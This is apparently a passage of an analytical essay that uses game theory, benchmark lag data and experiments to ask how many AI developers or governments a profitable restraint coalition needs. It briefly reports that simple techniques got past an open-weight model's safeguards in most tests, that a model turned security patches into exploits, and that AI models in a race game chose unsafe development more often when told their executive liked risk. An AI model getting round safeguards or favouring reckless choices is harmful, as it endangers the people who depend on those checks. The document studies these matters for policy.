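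The leaders have at least seven fast followers: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China, and Meta and Amazon in the United States. Some are very close. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58.

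That makes about ten companies, all in two countries. If each were certain to cause a catastrophe unless it held back, k would be about ten for a coalition of companies. It could be as low as two for a coalition of governments, if each government could control the companies on its territory.

The number of actors who must supply safety rises sharply when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the weights back. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The model has about three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). That is far too large for a home computer, but many companies, universities and governments could run it.

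### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open release, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175. Several earlier flagship models had been roughly two to six months behind. After a release, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind.

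Other measurements mostly give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the period from January 2026, compared with about three in a similar analysis the previous October. Barry compared the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with that of earlier closed models and found a delay of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the older GLM-5.2 and put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models.

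The estimated gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Overall, the estimates range from about two to ten months, with no clear trend.

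### Why k grows with time

In the simple sum, a newcomer that adds its own separate danger leaves k unchanged, but this is a good approximation only when the dangers are small. In the formula above, each additional outsider reduces the chance that no outsider causes a catastrophe, and so reduces what the members gain by holding back. A newcomer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe reduces that gain by 1%, and one with a 50% chance cuts it in half.

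Suppose again that each racing developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, with the same costs as before. With ten developers, k is 1. It rises to 3 with twenty developers, 6 with thirty and 12 with forty. If 32 or more developers refuse to join, no coalition is profitable, however many others take part.

AI capabilities spread quickly enough for this to matter. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year. At that rate, an ability that three companies have today could reach the fast followers within months and anyone with a powerful home computer in about a year.

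Open release also changes who has to exercise restraint. Before a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it can keep the model out of other people's hands on its own. Afterwards, every user who could cause harm with the model is another possible weak link, and no coalition could sign them all up. A coalition against that danger therefore has to include the developers that publish weights, even if their models are months behind the frontier. Government oversight has partly missed these developers. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risk but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

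### What is a delay worth?

Suppose the leading companies stop improving their models while followers, four months behind, continue at the same speed. The frontier stays where it is for four months, until the followers reach it and move on. Every later advance then arrives four months later than it would have. The leaders would get the same delay by pausing for four months and then resuming. Stopping for longer would remove whatever danger their own future models added, but it would not slow the frontier further.

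The delay would be longer if the followers depended on the leaders' models or on chips the coalition could withhold, and shorter if the leaders' customers and researchers moved to the followers.

Hacking ability is a real example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave access only to selected organisations. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an openly released model had similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the open model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI found that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each.

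In the meantime, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is substantial work for a delay of about five months, and the delay required only one company. But this is Anthropic's account of its own policy's success, and finding a vulnerability does not fix it. Anthropic had also restricted access to a finished model, which is a smaller sacrifice than not building one.

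The value of a longer or broader pause depends on how people use the time. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 3.5, a four-month delay breaks even for a member if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3.5 percentage points, or nearly 0.9 points per month. Merely waiting would be unlikely to achieve that, because the same dangerous systems would arrive four months later.

They could use the time to recruit the followers, or to develop safety methods that outsiders would also adopt. Such methods would make a later coalition easier to form. In the example with forty developers, cutting each one's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 5% would reduce k from 12 to 5.

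## How do race payoffs change the required size?

In the standard climate model, cutting emissions costs a country about the same whether or not other countries cut theirs. An AI developer that holds back bears a direct cost too, but it also loses ground to every rival that keeps going. This loss is largest for a developer that holds back alone, shrinks as rivals join, and disappears once they all have.

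Climate policy has a mild version of the same problem, since a carbon tax can push steelmaking into countries without one. The problem is more severe with AI because some governments expect the first country to build very advanced AI to dominate the rest, which nobody expects of the last country burning coal.

### Adding a race payoff to the five-actor example

In the earlier example, A causes 50% of the total risk, B 30%, C 10%, D 6% and E 4%. Each member loses 3.5 by exercising restraint. If A and B form a coalition, each gains 4.0, so k is 2.

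The race payoff, r, is what a member would lose if outsiders had the whole race to themselves. It adds r × (the outsiders' share of the risk) to each member's cost. This formula uses the outsiders' share of the risk in place of their share of the race, which assumes that the most dangerous developers are also the most advanced.

Suppose r is 5. A and B leave 20% of the race to outsiders, which adds 1.0 to each member's cost. Each then has a total cost of 4.5 and a gain of still only 4.0, so the pair does not profit. If C joins, each member's gain rises to 4.5 and the cost falls to 4.0, so all three profit. If r is 12, the same three would each have a cost of 4.7 and a gain of 4.5, so they also need D, which lowers the cost to 3.98 and raises the gain to 4.8.

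In general, the members must account for at least (3.5 + r) / (5 + r) of the risk.

| Race payoff r | Share of risk needed | Smallest profitable coalition | Cost to each member | Gain to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | A and B | 3.50 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 85% | A, B and C | 4.00 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 91% | A, B, C and D | 3.98 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 97% | All five | 3.50 | 5.0 |

Some of these members are replaceable. D could take C's place when r is 5, and E could take D's place when r is 12. But as r rises, more actors can block the coalition by refusing to join. With no race payoff, A could do without B by recruiting everyone else, but any race payoff rules that out. Once r passes 10, C can also block the coalition, and once r passes 32.5, so can E, which causes only 4% of the danger.

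The coalition of all five is profitable however large r is, because no one is left outside to gain an advantage over its members. Each member gains 5.0 and gives up 3.5. A race payoff can therefore make a small coalition impossible even though restraint by everyone remains profitable.

A race payoff can also make it worthwhile to pay the last outsiders to join. With no race payoff, E's joining would be worth 0.2 to each of the other four, or 0.8 in all, far less than the 3.3 that E would give up. When r is 20, it would be worth 1.0 to each, or 4.0 in all, so the four could compensate E and still gain. This assumes that E gains little by continuing to race alone. If staying out brought E more than an extra 0.7, the four's gain would no longer cover the compensation.

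The example gives every actor the same r, which is unrealistic. A company that falls behind loses customers, while a government may fear losing a war.

### When is pausing the best reply?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could each build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically useful thinking. Each state either races or pauses. Pausing means going slowly enough to be completely safe, so a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

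The model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, so at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of catastrophe is measured against the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty determines how much luck matters. When it is low, a small edge in speed nearly decides the race.

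Take two equal states, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × the cost of catastrophe).

This value stays above 0.5 until catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that ratio, a state whose rival is pausing does better by pausing too.

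A state whose rival is racing has much less reason to pause. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win and is taking the same risk. Pausing is better only if the harm from catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times the value of a safe win.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for equal states:

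| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses, above | Pause if the rival races, above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds", including Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In Preemption, below the first threshold, both states race. In Trust, between the first and second thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does. In Safe Harmony, above the second threshold, both pause.

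The fourth world, Subversion, arises only between unequal states. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, Subversion occurs when the harm from catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win. Above 3.6, both states pause, so an uneven race can reach Safe Harmony when catastrophe is much less harmful than an even race would require.

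For two equal states, k is 1 in Safe Harmony, because each state would gain by pausing alone. In Trust, k is 2, and the pair is stable once it has formed. In Preemption, k is also 2, because both states would be better off if both paused, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

Joint pausing always beats joint racing in this model because delay carries no loss. The model can therefore show whether a pact would be stable, but its profitability is assumed. In reality, a pause postpones medical advances and economic growth. When the loss from catastrophe is 1.6 times the value of a safe win, each state's expected payoff is 0.5 if both pause and about 0.19 if both race. The pact would stop being profitable if delay reduced each state's payoff by more than about 0.31, nearly a third of the value of a safe win.

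### Does a worse catastrophe deter racers?

According to Roussel and colleagues, states stop if the potential catastrophe is terrible enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, two developers decide when to deploy an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most kinds of thinking. A catastrophe would hurt both developers equally, whoever caused it, so the harm reduces the payoffs for going first and going second by the same amount and cancels out when a developer compares them.

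Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each developer 20, and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. The expected cost of catastrophe is 4 for each developer. The first to deploy expects 80% of the prize, minus 4, minus 1. The other expects to lose 4. Going first is therefore better than going second if the prize is worth more than 1.25. But the prize must be worth more than 6.25 for the first developer to be better off than if nobody deployed.

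Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because developers in it deploy even though they expect to lose. If the loss from a catastrophe is 40 instead of 20, the region runs from 1.25 to 11.25. A worse catastrophe does not slow developers down, but they expect to lose from more of their deployments.

Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But the comparison that produces the suicide region leaves out the case in which neither developer deploys. If the prize is worth 4, the first developer expects to lose 1.8 and the second 4. Both would get zero if both waited, so an agreement to wait would be profitable for both. Neither would gain by breaking it unless it expected the other to break it first. The developers are in something like the Trust world, and they race because they do not trust each other.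 If the prize is worth more than 6.25, the agreement is harder to sustain, because whoever breaks it expects to gain.

Tan argues that the cancellation still applies with more than two racers. If so, a single deployment exposes everyone to the full risk. Safety is then a pure weakest-link good, and the required coalition size k equals the number of racers.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a condition under which an agreement holds. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. Suppose the first to reach AGI gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both develop normally, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country 2.4 on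 average before the shared cost, which is 30% of the difference between 10 and 2. If the shared cost is below 2.4, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma and both accelerate. If it is above 2.4, neither gains by accelerating while the other develops normally.

Even then, it is also stable for both countries to accelerate, however high the shared cost. Once one country has accelerated, the other cannot avoid the cost by holding back, so it might as well improve its chance of winning. The cost cancels out of its decision, as Tan also describes. Tan attributes the difference between the two results to timing. The RAND countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's developers assume their rival is already racing.

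Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also described the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoners' dilemma. They pointed out that a government wants to race if it believes that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that states put survival first, but that these same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep a coalition together once its members expect one another to hold back, but it does little to create that expectation.

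Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to hold back or accelerate, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. If it doesn't arrive, they collect the ordinary profits from AI and choose again. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these profits matter most, and each country can deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently after a violation. The threat works if the profits are higher when both hold back than when both accelerate. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds are left to punish a violation. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain when it starts early, when the danger seems least urgent.

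### How much would a cheat gain?

In *Part III* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) roughly quantify the temptation to break an AI agreement. These guarantees would be special processors, built into AI chips, that could prove how the chips were being used.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperation at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and losing or catastrophe at 0. They assume at least a 10% chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for everyone. A state that breaks the agreement first therefore expects at most 1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning the resulting race. This is less than 1 as long as its chance of winning is below 74%. If the other members detect the violation quickly, the violator's chance of winning should stay close to 50%, and the agreement is stable.

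The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls from 74% to 56%, and even a modest head start would make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie think the value would be between 2 and 10 for a state that wants as many resources as possible, and close to 1 for one that mainly wants to keep what it has. They chose 1.5 as a compromise.

They acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Scoring both outcomes as zero makes racing look worse than it may seem to a government, and so makes the agreement look more stable.

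By the same calculation, a leading state with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from the race and only 1 from cooperation, so it may not join in the first place. The trailing state could offer it concessions worth a little more than 0.08 to join. These concessions go to the strongest racer, whereas in the five-actor example the members compensate a small outsider for joining.

Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm developers while AGI is far off, because each can see that its rivals aren't close. But near the end of a race, a developer that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation, so Tan would combine monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 20, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would delay deployment until deploying benefited the two developers taken together. This transfer lowers the race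 payoff itself, but its effect depends on the winner's willingness to keep the promise after winning.

### More racers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. They found that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that more information about the other teams can also raise the danger.

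In this model, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning, from zero, where it is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, to one, where it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the expected payoff for equal teams. When enmity is one, each team's payoff is the probability of avoiding disaster divided by the number of teams. Preventing an otherwise certain disaster would therefore be worth 50% of the prize to each of two teams but only 20% to each of five, because each of the five would have an 80% chance of losing to a rival, an outcome it values no more than disaster.

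A new racer that stays outside the coalition can also raise k by adding danger and weakening the members' position in the race. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, but they expect that a pause would make sense under a narrower range of conditions with more players.

Counting the racers is harder than modelling them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI. Projects with no chance of reaching the frontier hardly affect k, so the roughly ten companies counted in the previous section are a better guide.

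Dividing the same industry among more companies can also make it less careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which this division shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. It also describes Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a high enough shared risk rules out perpetual racing, so Tan's cancellation does not apply to every kind of race.

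### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

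In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), mutual restraint was profitable but fragile when the maximum risk was high. The prize was 100, split in a tie. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while a lone Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. If the race lasts nine rounds, its average length, and the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 each, and two who always choose Unsafe expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against someone who always chooses Safe expects about 99, because that player finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize and faces only a 10% risk of a setback.

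People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, averaged over all versions. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, also didn't predict how they played.

The rival's behaviour mattered more. Players were substantially more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose Unsafe more often when behind, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

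If the patterns hold up, they support the idea that an actor's willingness to hold back depends on what its rivals are doing. They provide little evidence about free-riding, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk and won, whereas an AI developer could endanger everyone. There were also only two players, so a pact between them would have left no one outside it.

Pham and colleagues extended the game to three, four and five companies, with AI models playing instead of people. The results varied by model, and Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of companies. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it that its company's executive liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

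It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These experiments therefore cannot show whether people or governments would become more reckless with more rivals.

### How large is the winner's advantage?

The case for a very high race payoff rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." The argument is that AI could do most work, including research into weapons and AI itself. If each system helps build a better one, a lead of a few months could grow faster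 than rivals could close it. Tan builds this into the suicide region by assuming that the loser gets approximately nothing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first to build AGI would gain such an advantage. Their first reason is that a lead may have to be very large to be decisive. An army with AI thirty generations ahead of today's might easily defeat one with AI fifteen generations ahead, but not one with AI twenty-nine generations ahead. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories take time to build even if an AI designs them quickly.

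A large lead may also be hard to keep. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs, and the leader's own progress may slow as extra computing power brings smaller improvements. A hostile state could steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at around level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. A state that feared domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

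They accept that a rapid cycle of self-improvement might produce a large lead, but argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case nobody would have the advantage.

These arguments vary in strength. Theft and copying reduce the value of being first, and the estimated lag of two to ten months for open models suggests that followers can keep up for now. But if progress speeds up, a six-month lag would mean a much larger gap in ability, and AI might also help the leader protect its models. The threat of sabotage lowers the value of winning only by making the race more violent, which harms both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't call any of their points conclusive, and they suggest only a modest reduction in the expected benefit of racing.

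Even a modest reduction in the payoffs from racing can change a state's best choice. In one prisoners' dilemma, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If the dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, a state whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing. If its rival races, however, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so no state would hold back alone. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

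The formulas from Roussel and colleagues show how much this dispute matters. With equal states and an uncertainty of 0.1, a winner's advantage below about 0.39 makes a joint pause stable even if catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. But if catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state facing a racing rival should pause only if the winner's advantage is below about 0.3. A moderate fall in the advantage could be enough to keep two states in a joint pause, but either state would pause alone only after a far larger fall.

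Governments have to act on how large they believe the advantage is, and they can influence one another's beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a full race to AGI, and that a state which started one could convince the other that it had to race too. In the five-actor example, a state convinced in this way would believe r was higher. If A and B raised their estimate of r from 2 to 5, they would no longer gain by holding back as a pair and would have to recruit C or D.

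## How do different risk estimates change who must belong?

So far, A, B, C, D and E have all estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe if all five race. But actors can disagree about this risk even when they agree about the prize. A member with a lower estimate gains less from the same agreement than one with a higher estimate. The cases below leave out the race payoff and change only the estimates.

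### Four sets of beliefs

As before, A causes 50% of the risk, B 30%, C 10%, D 6% and E 4%. A catastrophe would cost each actor 100, and restraint costs each 3.5.

Suppose B puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% while everyone else believes 5%. If only A and B hold back, they remove 80% of the risk. A gains 4.0, but B gains only 1.6 and ends up 1.9 behind. A has just 0.5 to spare, so it cannot make up B's loss. If C joins, the coalition removes 90% of the risk. A and C then each come out 1.0 ahead, and B ends up 1.7 behind. A and C can pay B 1.7 and still have 0.3 left between them. Without payments B will never join, because even perfect safety is worth only 2.0 to it, less than the 3.5 it gives up by holding back. A would then need C, D and E, and all four would only break even.

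Now suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% and B puts it at 2%. A estimates that holding back alone would cut the chance to 4%. That gains A 4.0 at a cost of 3.5, so k is 1. B keeps racing, and A cannot profitably pay it to stop, because B's restraint would be worth 2.4 to A and 0.6 to B, a total of 3.0, but would cost 3.5.

If A and B swap estimates, the average stays the same, but no coalition is profitable unless B pays A. A, which causes half the danger, now puts the risk at 2%, so any coalition is worth at most 2.0 to it, less than its cost of restraint. Without A, the others can remove only half the risk, which is too little to make restraint profitable for C, D or E. Restraint by A and B together is worth 1.6 to A and 6.4 to B and costs them 3.5 each, so any payment from B to A between 1.9 and 2.9 leaves neither worse off.

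| A's estimate | B's estimate | Smallest profitable coalition without transfers | Smallest with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | A and B | A and B |
| 5% | 2% | A, C, D and E | A, B and C |
| 8% | 2% | A alone | A alone |
| 2% | 8% | None | A and B |

Without transfers, even a coalition's least worried member must find restraint worthwhile, so for A and B as a pair, the lower of their two risk estimates has to reach about 4.4%. If members can make transfers to each other, only their average estimate matters, and the pair's average has to reach that same level.

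Transfers also let a party pay another to hold back while it keeps racing itself. In the last case, B would do best to pay A 2.5 and go on racing, which would leave B 1.5 ahead instead of at most 1.0. A government that feared falling behind would be unlikely to accept that deal.

### Paying the sceptic

The deal between A, B and C has little room for error. It fails if B's risk estimate drops below about 1.7% or if B demands more than 2.0. It also depends on estimates that may be wrong. If A puts the risk at 8% and the true figure is 2%, A gives up 3.5 for a benefit worth 1.0. Wrong estimates can make a wasteful coalition look profitable or a badly needed one look unprofitable.

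*The Anti-Paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) found that the right kind of difference between countries makes cooperation easier, although economists had once assumed that differences make it harder. In its model, as in the experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, each extra unit of the good costs more than the last, and a stable coalition of identical countries has only three members.

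Without transfers, most differences between countries reduce that number. The exception is a group in which the countries that benefit most also have the lowest costs. Finus and McGinty give an example with ten countries. Two receive 84% of the benefit between them and can supply the good very cheaply, while the other eight receive 2% each and have costs that rise more than a thousand times as steeply. All ten stay in the coalition, and their combined payoff is 51% higher than with no cooperation. The first two supply nearly all of the good, so the other eight have little to gain by leaving.

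With transfers, costs need not line up with benefits in this way. A coalition of everyone is stable if, for instance, one country receives 65% of the benefit and another 30%. A country that cares little about the good has done almost nothing to supply it, so its cheapest measures are still available. A country that cares a great deal has already used up its own cheap measures, so it can pay the less concerned country to take those steps instead, and the saving goes only to members.

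For AI, an actor's share of the benefit depends partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A worried government could pay an unworried one to take basic precautions, such as securing its laboratories against theft. The argument is weaker for all-or-nothing restraint, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. The five actors face that kind of choice, and B's disagreement with the rest raised k from 2 to 3 even with transfers.

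### Actors that regard restraint as a harm

Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero may see a slowdown as only a loss. *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2025) studies goods that some people want more of and others want less of. Its example is the return of wolves to the Netherlands and Germany, where conservationists spend money protecting the animals' habitat and sheep farmers spend money keeping them out.

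In the simplest case, one agent wants the level of the good to be 1 and the other wants it to be −1. They pull in opposite directions with equal force, so the level stays at 0 and each wastes effort worth 0.5. If both agree to stop, the level is still 0 and both save that effort.

Ansink and Weikard find that with more than two agents, a coalition of everyone is stable unless the agents are nearly alike. For example, three agents who want levels of 4, 5 and 6 can all agree, but three who want 5, 6 and 7 cannot. Agents in the second group all want much more than they have, and the levels they want are proportionally closer together, so each would rather let the others provide it.

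Two governments might save money in the same way if one was spending heavily to slow AI down and the other was spending to get around the limits. But agreeing to stop opposing each other would not necessarily make AI safer, because in the two-agent case the settlement leaves the level unchanged. Ansink and Weikard also assume that each side can undo what the other does, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

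### When one dissenter decides for everyone

In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses the case to illustrate a problem that arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, the person who most overestimates the benefits will act.

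In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. If ten AI developers each had to judge whether a dangerous model was safe to release, the most optimistic developer's judgment would probably determine whether it was released.

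The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any one party can block an action, as when a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it. Suppose an AI agreement is worth having, with a true value of 1, and each required member has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Two members would both approve it 71% of the time, four would all approve it 50% of the time, and ten would do so only 18% of the time. A small k therefore protects an agreement against honest mistakes as well as free-riding. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but governments that read the same research may make the same mistakes.

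Bostrom and colleagues suggest that parties in this position first share their evidence. If they still disagree, each should remember that its decision matters only if it is the outlier, and should demand a wider margin before acting. Failing that, each should defer to the group's decision even if it believes that decision is wrong. Under this norm, the most eager AI developer would wait for the others, and the most doubtful government would not block a treaty the rest wanted.

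Deference has drawbacks too, because lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) concede in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that history does not clearly support their principle, as a later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out.

### The saviour's trap

Developers can also agree on how dangerous AI is but disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Tan calls the result the "saviour's trap", in which a developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, to stop the rival from doing so.

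In the earlier example, deployment costs 1, a system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe costs each developer 20. Going first beats going second if the prize is worth more than 1.25. Suppose instead that a developer gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's only 75%. Going first then reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 1, which offsets the cost of deployment, so it prefers to go first for any positive prize. If a catastrophe would cost it 40, it prefers to go first even if winning brings a small loss. A worse catastrophe therefore strengthens the incentive to go first when each developer thinks its own system is safer, but has no effect on that incentive when developers consider their systems equally safe.

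Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of company leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a company needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy rivals. Such statements may be sincere, but they are weak evidence because the companies also have commercial reasons to compete at the frontier.

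Bostrom and colleagues needed only random errors to produce their result. Tan's trap arises only if each developer thinks it is the safer one, and two rivals cannot both be right about that. Like the rest of the suicide region, the trap also depends on each developer expecting the other to deploy. If the prize is worthless, the careful developer in the example expects to lose 5 whether it goes first or second, and nothing if both wait. Proof that the rival had stopped would remove the reason to hurry, even if neither developer came to trust the other's engineers more.

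### Does it help to know where the danger begins?

Actors may disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be or about how much restraint would prevent it. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, predicted that uncertainty about the severity of a catastrophe would not affect cooperation, but that uncertainty about the restraint needed to prevent it would usually destroy cooperation.

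Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the second prediction on 500 students in Magdeburg. Groups of ten bought poker chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

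The five versions of the game differed only in what the players knew about the number of chips they needed. Ten groups played each version.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

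In the second version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the last version, only one group had any chance, which was 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had calculated in advance where cooperation would break down. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the possible thresholds span ten chips, buying one more lowers the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. If they span twenty, the extra chip is worth only €0.75, and a selfish player will not buy it. Selfish players stop buying expensive chips once the range exceeds 15.8 chips.

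Nobody knows nearly that precisely what level of AI capability would make a catastrophe possible. Read literally, the experiment therefore suggests that fear of an unknown threshold will not hold an AI coalition together, but the dividing line depends on the stakes. If the players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, it would have been about 158 chips, wide enough to cover even the version of the game with the most uncertainty. A government that believed its whole population was at risk might cooperate under far more uncertainty than a student with €15 at stake.

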